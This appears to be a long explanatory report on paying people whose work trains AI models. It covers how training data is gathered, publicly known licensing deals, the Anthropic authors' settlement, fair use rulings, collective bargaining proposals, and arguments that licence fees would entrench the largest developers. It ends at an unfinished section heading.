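# Would paying data contributors change what frontier AI models learn and who controls them?

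## How models get their data and who is paid for it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and related models produce images, sound and video. Models learn from examples, nearly all of which trace back to people, such as reporters, novelists, programmers, photographers, forum users and doctors who grade answers for an hourly fee. Few of these people have been paid for their contributions. Since about 2023, AI companies have begun to pay for some data, but the payments have mostly been from a few companies to a few large content owners. Authors, publishers, economists and developers disagree about what would happen if AI companies paid much more.

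In this report, a contributor is a person whose writing, images, ratings, conversations or expert work goes into training a model. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains the most capable current models.

### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the human writer actually used. A confident wrong guess therefore produces a much larger error than a hesitant one. The software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine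 its output, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help it predict text.

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Datasets of this size come mainly from the open web, where crawlers (programs that follow links and save what they find) collect news articles, blogs, product reviews, Wikipedia entries, public code and posts from platforms such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. Developers add books, academic papers and transcripts. They have used most of this material without asking permission or paying for it.

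Pretraining also makes it hard to pay contributors afterwards. A single forum post changes a vast number of weights very slightly, and the finished model contains no record of which post had which effect. Dataset records are often poor even before training begins. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala et al., 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent had gaps in their licence information and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. A developer who wanted to pay each writer would often not know whom to pay.

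A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using much smaller and more carefully chosen data. People write model answers, which the model learns to imitate. People also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well with the second. Developers also give the model tasks that software can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution, fixing a bug in a program that comes with tests, or filing an expense claim in a mock office system. The model tries many times, and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. This technique is now a large part of post-training, and experts design many of the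 tasks and write the marking schemes.

The numbers of people can be small. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Yet this stage has the most direct bearing on conduct, on whether a model refuses a request, flatters the user, hedges, or leans to one side of a political question. (Developers also write rules of conduct themselves, and have models generate and grade training examples. Material that a model generates for training goes by the name of synthetic data.)

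Raters and experts normally get a wage or a fee, because the developer has to hire them before the data exists. Examples, ratings and tasks made to order like this are called commissioned data, and they now have a market of their own. Ordinary users also contribute to post-training, but without pay. Several developers train on consumers' conversations unless the user switches that off, and a click on the thumbs-down button also counts as a rating. Contrary to the popular picture, then, AI companies do pay some of the people who contribute to post-training, though they pay almost no one for pretraining data.

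Retrieval is the third route by which people's work reaches an AI product, and it involves no training. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election, the system runs a search, fetches a few articles and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The system can log each fetch and pay the publisher for it. An unhappy publisher can cut off access, which will make later answers worse. Once an article has been used in pretraining, its influence is spread through the model's weights, so a developer can't log or pay for each use, and the publisher has no practical way to remove it.

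Contracts follow the same division. A company pays for a training licence that lets it use material to change a model's weights, or a retrieval licence that lets it fetch and show material when the model answers. Many deals include both, and press releases are often vague about the proportions.

### A Reddit user, Reddit and Google

When a heating engineer explains on Reddit why a boiler keeps losing pressure, the engineer is the contributor. Reddit's terms let the engineer keep the copyright in the post, so the engineer is also the rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright in a work). The same terms give Reddit a broad licence to reuse the post and pass it on. Reddit is the aggregator, which holds the contributions of millions of people and sells access to them without paying the users who wrote them. Google is the buyer. Jia and colleagues put Google's payment to Reddit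 at $60 million a year and the value of Reddit's data licences by early 2024 at $203 million.

The engineer in this example owns the post but gets no money. Reddit gets all of it because it controls the servers, has the contractual right to sell, and can offer Google hundreds of millions of posts in one negotiation. A newspaper's staff reporter is also a contributor, but the employer usually owns the copyright, so the publisher is both rightsholder and seller. Whether the reporter gets any of the money depends on an employment contract or a union agreement to which the AI company is not a party. "Paying for data" can therefore mean paying contributors, rightsholders or aggregators, and the existing deals overwhelmingly pay the last two.

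### What the public deals show

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known data deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 and Google in 6. No amount was public for 57 of the deals. The disclosed amounts total $677.3 million, a conservative figure because the researchers used the low end wherever a report gave a range. Only 6 of the 73 deals had any mention of sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those 6 had a public dollar figure, which was $2,500.

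That last number may understate what creators have received, because a publisher could pass money on without announcing it. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample leans towards large, English-language, American agreements, and many contracts are confidential. Still, a buyer or seller who shared revenue with contributors would have good reason to advertise it, so the scarcity of such announcements is decent evidence that the practice is rare.

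Jia and colleagues found that when developers pay for data, they often pay a lump sum, with no visible provision for further payment if they retrain on the data or if the product succeeds. After such a sale, the seller has no financial interest in whether the data is accurate or in how the buyer uses it.

Rob Kelly, who once ran content licensing at a magazine company and now writes a newsletter on the subject, keeps a longer list. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) put it at 91 deals in June 2026. News publishers were party to 48 of them, and OpenAI was again by far the most frequent buyer, with 24. The list had reached 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), an account of an interview with him. Kelly stresses that buyers' priorities have changed. The vast majority of deals announced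 in 2024 included training, but by his count training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent, and retrieval is catching up. His June figures also show that deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026.

There are two reasons to be a little careful with this. "Included training" and "training is the emphasis" are different measures, so the fall is probably gentler than the two figures side by side suggest. And the list covers only what companies choose to announce or reporters dig up. Media and the Machine passes on a guess from a former Meta dealmaker that 50 to 100 private deals may exist for every public one. If that is even roughly right, some of the apparent shift may come from what gets announced. A retrieval deal puts a newspaper's name and links in front of users, which both sides like to publicise, whereas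 a purchase of training material can stay quiet. (One supplier told Kelly that an AI company had paid for a database of dog barks. There was no press conference.)

News publishers' agreements with AI companies commonly cover the use of articles as reference points for users' queries, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running tally of the news industry's deals and lawsuits. As of mid-October, the latest signings included Reach and CNN with Google, and Australia's Nine Entertainment with Microsoft. The reported sums vary by a factor of about twenty among sellers.

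| Buyer | Seller | Reported sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | about $250 million over five years | Jia and colleagues |
| Google | The New York Times | $100 million | The Media Copilot |
| Google | Reddit | $60 million a year | Jia and colleagues |
| Meta | News Corp | up to $50 million a year | Tobitt |
| OpenAI | Bennett, Coleman (*Times of India*) | perhaps $5 million a year | Tobitt |
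| OpenAI | Indian Express Group | perhaps $3 million a year | Tobitt |

The sellers in the table are all companies with large archives and legal departments, not individuals. Kelly describes a squeeze on mid-sized publishers. Big publishers have lawyers and very small ones mostly want readers to find them, but mid-sized ones lack lawyers and still care about being paid.

### The Anthropic settlement

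The largest known payment to authors came from a lawsuit. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a permanent "central library". A trial over the piracy was due that December, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

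The $1.5 billion settlement covers a little over 482,000 books, which comes to about $3,100 a title before deducting $101 million for the lawyers. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) gives the same per-title figure. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. The number of books covered is far below the 7 million pirated files for several reasons, including duplicates and the requirement that a book's copyright had been registered in the United States in time. Many foreign and self-published authors had never registered theirs.

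The settlement is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found in all the public deals with a stated price, but it is not the going rate for training data. Alsup had already found the training lawful, so Anthropic paid to end the claim over pirated copies. The company received no continuing licence, and the authors will receive no royalty when later Claude models are trained on later books. Alsup's ruling also approved of another method that Anthropic had used, which was to buy printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and train on the scans. On that reasoning, a company can lawfully train on a novel for the price of one second-hand copy. Some authors and publishers declined to join the settlement and are still suing.

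### Whether developers need permission

American law has no settled answer, because fair use depends on the facts of each case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. In the same month as Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though largely because the plaintiffs had failed to prove harm to their market, and he suggested that others might succeed. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on AI training for the first time, and the developer lost. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine with training questions that its contractors wrote from headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, and sold it as a substitute for Westlaw. The court focused on what the product was for, as Brinsa explained in *Fair Use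 Looks Past the Model* (2026), and Ross's product served the same purpose as the material copied. But Ross's system wrote no text of its own, and the judges said they were not deciding a generative AI case. A more telling test is under way in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In November, Judge Sidney Stein had the fair use motions and 56 briefs from outsiders before him, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and backs neither side, has argued that the training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If Stein took that view, American developers would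 need retrieval licences but could do without most training licences, which is roughly where the market seems to be heading anyway.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and the EU's AI Act treats model training as falling under that rule. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the arrangement as balanced but concedes that it depends on standard machine-readable notices. Separately, an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Britain has no equivalent exception for commercial training, so companies need a licence to copy protected works there for that purpose. The government had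 wanted to move to an opt-out system but dropped that as its preferred option on March 18, 2026. By October it had yet to set out what it would do instead, as Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister for creative industries in which she also asked which minister was now in charge of the matter. The British courts are unlikely to clarify the rules on training soon. Getty Images has taken its case against the image-generator company Stability AI to the Court of Appeal, but during the trial it dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining question is whether a model trained abroad can count as an infringing copy once it arrives in Britain.

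When a developer expects to win in court, the price it pays for a licence will reflect what it gets besides permission, such as clean files, text behind a paywall, a live feed or an end to a lawsuit. Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, ended its suit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

### What payment could change

Arguments for and against paying contributors concern three outcomes: what models learn, who can build them, and who influences how they behave. Payment could change one of these without changing the others. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts that people were already writing for free. The deal gives those people no influence over Gemini, but a start-up that cannot match the fee may have to do without the posts. If a developer instead hired nurses in Lagos to write and grade medical tasks, its model might learn much more about medicine in Nigeria, but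 the nurses would have no more say over the model's rules than any other user. A contract that let a group of contributors veto certain uses of a model could greatly affect its behaviour even if the payment were trivial.

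## The case for paying through collective bargaining

Some researchers think payment could improve all three outcomes at once if contributors negotiate as groups. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, scientists, artists and others who produce information appoint organisations to bargain with AI companies over pay, what the companies may do with the resulting models, and what they must report. Nicholas Vincent is a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, and Hanlin Li works at the University of Texas at Austin. Matt Prewitt, a former antitrust lawyer, is president of the RadicalxChange Foundation, which has promoted versions of the idea since 2020. The paper supports its proposal with reasoning and contains no new experiments.

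### Data as labour and data dignity

Much of that reasoning predates ChatGPT. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who now works at Microsoft, proposed that people should earn money from the data they generate online. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl co-wrote, restated the proposal in economic terms. Companies usually treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. If they treated it as labour, they would have to pay for it, and people would have a reason to supply more data and take more care over it.

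Users get free services in return for their data, but they can't negotiate the terms when a few platforms do most of the buying. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary on the paper for the Brookings Institution, explain that a monopsonist, or dominant buyer, keeps prices low and buys less than would be efficient. To counter this, they suggested "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data. Today's market for training data is somewhat concentrated. A few companies made more than 40 percent of the public deals that Jia and colleagues collected, though that share is split among rivals and falls well short of what a single buyer would have.

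Lanier also calls the idea data dignity, a name that emphasises credit more. In a 2023 talk, summarised in UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he described a large model as a collaboration among the people whose text and images went into it. Software would work out whose contributions had most influenced a given answer, and those people could then get credit and perhaps money. How well software can trace that influence is disputed.

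In *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, Prewitt opposed giving each person a property right in data, because one person's data is usually about other people too. A home address is the address of everyone else in the household, and a DNA test reveals something about every cousin. Prewitt therefore wanted people to join coalitions, vote on how companies could use the members' data, and leave for another coalition if they disliked the result. The essay describes an imagined future in which a coalition that can't agree terms with Slack, a workplace messaging service, takes its members off the service.

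### Why published information is cheap

In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying one more unit. For bread, that price still covers the flour and the baker's time. But nearly all the cost of information is in the first copy. A newspaper might spend $50,000 in salaries on an investigation, while another copy of the finished article costs practically nothing, so a price near the cost of copying will never cover the next investigation. Vincent and colleagues take this point from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who also noted in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

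Societies have dealt with the problem in several ways. Copyright and patents let producers charge for copies, governments fund research, and companies keep findings secret or use their market power to profit from them. The difficulty of using published information has also given its producers some protection. Hardly anyone would read twenty years of a trade magazine about commercial refrigeration, so a reader with a question bought the magazine or hired somebody who knew the field. A language model can absorb the whole archive and restate its facts in new words, and copyright doesn't protect facts. Vincent and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between what information is worth to society and what its producers can earn from it.

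On their account, most of the difference goes to whoever can gather information at scale and act on it. Published information helps people in proportion to their ability to exploit it, which increasingly depends on capital. A graduate student and Google can download the same open dataset of protein measurements, but Google also has the computers, laboratories and lawyers to exploit it. Prewitt had earlier compared this to the arrival of the printing press. An author could rent a press and print a few copies, but if the book sold, a larger publisher would print many copies of its own edition and pay the author nothing. Britain's first copyright act, in 1710, gave authors some protection.

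The copying argument applies best to work that is already public. It doesn't apply to commissioned data, which nobody can copy before it exists. Even some published work fetches a high price when the seller is as large as News Corp. A price near zero seems most likely for smaller producers whose work is already on the open web. In the published version of their paper, Vincent and colleagues address the abstract to small and medium-sized producers, which seems right.

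A developer that wanted to pay such people would find it hard to do so alone. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes a memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and became public as an exhibit in the authors' lawsuit. The memo proposed giving people a share of the profits from models trained on their data, in the form of equity. According to RadicalxChange, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the margin that things might settle into such an arrangement eventually, but not without "hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". No AI company has adopted the plan or publicly proposed it. RadicalxChange says this is because no company can afford to pay while its competitors train on the same material for free. An organisation that struck the same bargain with every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

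### Two newspapers and one buyer

A small example shows why contributors who sell separately get so little. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of current affairs, and each extra point is worth $1 million to the developer. Training the model on newspaper A raises the score to 56, as does training it instead on newspaper B, which covers much the same events. Training it on both raises the score to 57.

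When the papers negotiate separately, each can charge at most $1 million. If A asks for $2 million while B asks for $1 million, the developer will buy only B and lose one point. Together they therefore collect at most $2 million for articles that raise the score by 7 points. Five of those points come from what both papers report, and neither can charge for them because the developer could get them from the other.

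Now suppose one agent negotiates for both papers and can refuse for both. The developer has to choose between 57 points with the papers and 50 without them, so it would pay up to $7 million. It would pay less if it bargained well, but an even split would still give the papers $3.5 million. The advantage of bargaining together grows with the number of sellers. If ten newspapers covered the same events, the tenth might add a few hundredths of a point, while losing all ten would still lower the score by about 7 points.

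This depends on the sellers being substitutes. If A owned a set of exam questions and B owned the answers, and neither was any use without the other, each could threaten to take away the whole gain by refusing to sell, so selling separately would put them in a strong position. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy* describes people's outputs as rarely unique, which suggests substitutes, but "worth exponentially more when massively combined", which suggests complements. Both can be true at different scales. A model learns little from ten thousand forum posts and a great deal from ten billion, but one more post after that makes no measurable difference. For ordinary web text, frontier developers are well past the point at which any one contributor matters.

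Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) analyzed a similar overlap in personal data in *Too Much Data*. In their model, a platform buys data to predict its users' characteristics, and users dislike being predictable. One user's data also helps the platform predict similar users, an effect on third parties that economists call an externality. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the lowest price a user will accept is the value she puts on privacy multiplied by the extra information her data reveals about her. As more people sell, the platform already knows more about her, so her data adds less and her price falls.

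Take two users who value privacy equally, at v, and whose characteristics have a correlation of ρ. If the other user keeps her data private, each will accept v/2. If the other user sells, each will accept

v(2 − ρ²)² / 2(4 − ρ²).

The second price is also 0.5v with no correlation, but about 0.22v with a correlation of 0.9. The platform can then buy both users' data for about 0.44v, which is less than the 0.5v it would pay for one user's data alone.

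The model also allows for an outcome in which both users refuse to sell. At a correlation of 0.9 and any price between 0.22v and 0.5v, a user does best to sell if she expects the other to sell, and to refuse if she expects the other to refuse. The platform, which sets the prices, gets the outcome in which both sell at a low price. An organisation that could assure each user that the other would refuse could get them both a higher price. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a different remedy, a mediator that removes from each user's data whatever it reveals about others. They also found that competition between platforms does not fix the low prices and can make users and platforms worse off overall.

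The model fits newspapers only loosely. Its prices fall because sellers have less privacy left to protect, whereas A and B get a low price because the buyer has less left to gain. Acemoglu and colleagues think people sell too much data, while Vincent and colleagues fear people will produce too little. But in both the model and the newspaper example, when data overlaps, each seller's price reflects only the information the buyer still lacks.

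### What bargaining could win

Vincent and colleagues argue that information today is either privately controlled or public, in which case the richest companies can benefit most from it. A bargaining organisation would create a third possibility by holding a large pool of its members' material and releasing it to particular buyers on particular terms.

Vincent and colleagues expect collective bargaining to give models better and more varied data to learn from. People who share in the gains have a reason to supply accurate work, while people who get nothing may publish less, keep their findings secret or stop trying to get things right. Volunteers could also give up if they come to believe that free software and open science mainly enrich a few companies. At worst, Vincent and colleagues foresee a collapse in the supply of truthful human-made information and in the demand for it. But most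 of the people who wrote the open web did so without pay, so it is hard to say from theory alone how strongly they would respond to being paid or not.

The second expected gain is less concentrated power. Vincent and colleagues warn of a "capital singularity", in which investors discover that the surest way to profit from AI is to keep pooling more money under fewer decision-makers. Many lasting organisations with control over valuable data would work against that. Some might offer their data under open licences that exclude only the market leaders, so small developers would pay nothing. This is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that once AI makes information easy to use, capital will be the main thing separating winners from losers. If cheap models let a firm of five people do what used to take five hundred, power could instead become less concentrated.

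Contracts could also give contributors some influence over behaviour, by ruling out certain uses of a model or requiring the developer to disclose what it trained on. An organisation with material that no developer has seen could also use it to test models without the risk that they had memorised the answers.

Vincent has since added some practical details in Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*. Collectives would use standard contracts with separate terms for training and retrieval, and with rules on whether anyone could train another model on the outputs. They would often do better to sell a continuing supply than an archive, because they could still withhold future articles in a dispute. Vincent imagines a journalist in 2030 whose union has pooled her work with that of 50,000 other writers. She gets quarterly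 reports on which companies trained on it, along with a welcome but not life-changing payment.

Vincent also argues that most AI companies would benefit, because they too sell text that others can copy. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. In Vincent's invented example, a developer stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to such a competitor. The developer supports stricter rules for everyone's data, pays $2 billion for past use and $1 billion for the next year's data, and keeps the contracts, which leaves it $2 billion better off than if it had lost them. But a developer would do better still under rules that protected its outputs and exempted its own training. Vincent concedes that any developer would take such an exemption if it could get one, so the companies' support depends on governments refusing to offer it.

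### Why not rely on regulation or open models?

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have the political influence to weaken it, legislators react slowly, and governments would have to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that general rules on AI would give anyone a new reason to produce local information, such as reports of a town's planning meetings.

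Vincent and colleagues' plan also needs help from governments, starting with assurances that joint bargaining will not break competition law. Prewitt argued in an earlier essay that the law must go much further and require companies to negotiate. Prewitt thought coalitions could never grow from grassroots organising alone, because companies would bypass them and buy from the cheapest sellers. If that is right, permission to organise may not achieve much, and the proposal looks more like regulation than Vincent and colleagues suggest.

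Open models, whose weights anyone can download, would let more people use AI without a leading company's permission. Vincent and colleagues say this might not spread power very far, because the best closed models may keep their lead and making money from an open model may still take a lot of capital. They do not oppose openness, however. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes combining open models with closed datasets under collective control, and the foundation has helped to design such a dataset for recordings of British choirs.

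The argument still depends on whether contributors can organise and stay united, which economic theory can't settle. In the newspaper example, once A has refused to sell, B alone is worth 6 points to the developer. B could then make up to $6 million by selling separately, compared with $1.75 million as its half of an evenly bargained joint deal. A has the same incentive, and if both sell separately, they are back to $1 million each. Outsiders can also undo an agreement without meaning to, which Vincent calls "accidental scabbing". In Vincent's example, a writers' collective is negotiating when a research group releases a large set of free textbooks on the same subjects, which could push the collective's price to zero. A larger collective would be less exposed to this but could become unwieldy or charge too much, and Vincent leaves the right size to be found by experiment.

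## The case that payment would strengthen the largest companies

Some lawyers, investors and competition scholars think paying data contributors would protect the companies that already lead. An organisation that can charge a leading developer $7 million will presumably ask the next developer for the same amount, and the next one may not have it. Hunter Walk, a start-up investor, said in February 2024, "Every time OpenAI cuts a check for training data, an unlaunched competitive startup dies." In November 2025 ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran a series of articles developing the argument.

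### Fixed costs and exclusive deals

If a news archive costs every buyer $100 million a year, a developer with 500 million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $100. A start-up has to find the money before it has any users. Christian Peukert, in one of the ProMarket articles, adds the cost of staff to negotiate large agreements, audit them and fit the content into a training pipeline. Walk treats a model's quality as roughly the product of its technical approach, its training data and how quickly it learns from feedback. Small teams can have a better approach, but it won't help them much if they can't afford the data.

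Payment would favor the largest companies partly because of how sellers charge. If a seller charged 1 percent of the buyer's revenue for an archive, a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. But Jia and colleagues found that lump sums are common. Even with a percentage deal, a start-up would still have to pay lawyers.

A publisher can sell the same archive many times, so it would normally sell to small developers too, at a price they can afford. But a leading developer could pay for exclusive access. Suppose the leader makes $10 billion a year without competition. If a rival gets the same archive, competition lowers prices, and the leader makes $6 billion and the rival $2 billion. The leader would then pay up to $4 billion a year to keep the archive to itself, while the rival would pay at most $2 billion for access, so the leader can outbid even a well-funded rival. This strategy works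 best when one company is far ahead and the archive has no close substitute. If there are several leaders, each would prefer that another pay to keep newcomers out.

Peukert notes that early access or volume discounts can have much the same effect as an exclusivity clause. Kristelia García, another ProMarket contributor, calls the result a "data moat". She expects archives from before about 2022 to become especially valuable because the web now contains so much AI-generated text. She also describes OpenAI's deals with Reddit and News Corp as exclusive. That seems too strong, since Reddit also sells to Google and News Corp to Meta, but all three buyers are very large companies.

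### How paying could change the law

A start-up that can't afford News Corp's articles could still scrape other news from the open web, as long as courts treat training as fair use. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor think the deals could take away that option.

The argument starts from one factor in fair use cases, the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Courts used to ask mainly whether the copying had cost the owner sales. Increasingly they also count lost licence fees, if a market for those licences exists or is developing. There was no market for AI training licences when the first lawsuits began in 2022. Since then, AI companies have told judges that they don't need permission while signing licensing deals, even with owners who had not sued them, as Amazon did with The New York Times. Each deal gives later plaintiffs some evidence that a market exists.

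A company might undermine its own defence because its rivals would lose more. OpenAI and a few others trained their early models without paying. If courts come to require licences, the leaders can afford them, but a newcomer would have to pay from the start. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". They compare it to music streaming, where the established services spent almost a decade paying a royalty they arguably didn't owe before Congress made it compulsory for everyone.

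Lemley and Noti-Victor do not claim to know the companies' motives. The law is uncertain, and a developer might buy a licence for ordinary reasons and regard the harm to its competitors as a bonus. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, so his clients would benefit if judges gave the deals little weight. The lawyer Michael Weinberg made a shorter version of the argument in August 2024. He expected AI companies' lawyers to limit the damage by writing contracts in which the companies pay for convenient bulk access to data, not for the right to train on it.

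Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to examine settlements for harm to competitors, and to ignore licensing deals when a use is transformative enough. Counting those deals would be circular, because a use would stop being fair as soon as somebody agreed to pay for it. They cite Google's scanning of millions of books for a search tool. A judge rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme, and an appeals court later held that the scanning was fair use.

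The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence in September 2026 gives the worry some support. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court found that a market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". It did so even though no outside company had licensed them, partly because Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes. But the ruling also complicates Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory, because if a court can find a market where nobody has bought anything, start-ups could lose the fair use defence even if OpenAI never signed another deal. If the New York court instead accepts the government's view that training is fair use, the deals will have much less effect on developers who did not sign them. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reported that the Justice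 Department had applied a similar cost argument to whole countries, warning that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage.

A bad precedent hurts a start-up only if copyright owners enforce it, and Jing (2026) argues in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* that they have little reason to try. A lawsuit over training data costs about the same whether the defendant is a $100 billion company or a start-up with four engineers, but the start-up will go bankrupt before it pays. Nearly all the defendants so far have been rich. Jing, who investigated the AI industry at the US Federal Trade Commission, points to a similar pattern in patents. Firms that exist mainly to sue over patents are about twice as likely to sue a company whose cash holdings are one standard deviation higher. The legal risk may still deter investors, but Jing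 thinks they will worry less once they understand whom copyright owners sue.

Ross is a counterexample to Jing's argument. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), three computer science students founded the company after entering an IBM competition, and some law firms switched to it from Westlaw. The company is now defunct. Jing's calculation leaves out one reason Thomson Reuters had to sue, which was to stop a competitor, and that reason applies even if the competitor can't pay damages. Jing's argument seems sound for a newspaper considering a lawsuit against a small chatbot company, but much weaker for a copyright owner that sells AI products itself.

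Jing also concedes that collective licensing could make small developers worth pursuing, because one organisation could send standard demands to hundreds of them at little extra cost. That is a problem for the plan that Vincent and colleagues favour, unless the collectives exempted small developers.

### Who collects the money

Weinberg doubts that the deals help most contributors either. A big media company supplies only a small part of a training dataset, but it can embarrass an AI company in public and has the lawyers to sue it. It can therefore demand more money than its contribution to the model would justify. It also has no reason to set a standard for everyone else, since it can't claim money that goes to independent illustrators or forum users. The contracts are mostly secret, so an illustrator can't use them to work out a fair price. Weinberg expects something like Spotify, where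 the large labels and a few stars do well and most musicians get fractions of a penny. He objects that large companies are using the slogan "creators should be paid" to justify deals from which most creators get nothing, though he also thinks it would be a bad idea for AI companies to pay everybody.

Few of the deals that Jia and colleagues collected include revenue sharing, which fits this account. Weinberg also claims that early sellers use up money that would have gone to others. That is harder to establish, because it assumes that AI companies have a roughly fixed budget for licences, and a few large deals might lead them to budget for more.

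Peukert predicts a "dual consolidation", with fewer large publishers selling to fewer large AI companies. Like Vincent and colleagues, Peukert expects creators who are left out to share less, which would leave developers who rely on the open web with older and narrower data. Models would also learn more from professional and corporate sources, and less from languages and communities with little commercial media. Peukert supports the concern about older data with a field experiment on news recommendations, in which personalisation stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without new data on what each user had read. But most of what a language model learns, such as how to write a contract or what causes anaemia, goes out of date far more slowly than a reader's interest in a news story.

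Large publishers might not benefit for long. In an update to his post, Walk shared a reader's point that fewer AI companies would mean fewer bidders for content. If payment drove out most of those companies, the publishers that had welcomed it could face the dominant buyer that Lanier and Weyl warned about.

### Whether stronger rights would help smaller developers

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He thinks the AI industry is fairly competitive and that weak copyright is the more likely market failure.

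Weak rights over data, rather than licence fees, can leave small developers without it. Suppose a carefully checked set of medical translations costs $10 million to produce, and ten developers would each pay $2 million for it. If the producer can prevent unauthorised copying, it sells to all ten and collects $20 million, and each developer gets the data for a fifth of what it cost to make. If the first buyer can pass on copies, or other developers can take them without paying, the producer would earn only $2 million, so it never starts the project. The only company that will make such a dataset is one that can earn back the whole $10 million through its own search engine or cloud business, and that company has no reason to share it.

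Copyhype (2025), a blog on copyright, uses Barnett's argument to dispute the view that looser copyright would protect competition. Its main example is Anthropic's book-scanning project, for which the company hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic treated the dataset's existence as a trade secret. A start-up could hardly do the same, but it might be able to buy access to a scanned library if someone were selling it. Copyhype blames AI companies for the shortage of sellers. Meta, for instance, began looking for book licences but gave up after finding most of the titles on a pirate site.

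The translation example holds only if copyright is the producer's only way to control copies. A company that makes data specially for AI developers can keep it off the web and limit its use by contract, so it may not need much help from copyright. Books and journalism depend on copyright more because they have to reach the public. Barnett also accepts that negotiating licences one at a time is too expensive for individuals and small firms, so stronger rights would do little for them without an intermediary.

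Owners who have the right to sell their data can also refuse to sell it. This can hurt small developers when the owner is a competitor, though strong rights help them when the owners are specialists who want as many customers as possible. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that Thomson Reuters turned down a request for a licence before Ross obtained the material through a contractor.

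### Whether data is a barrier at all

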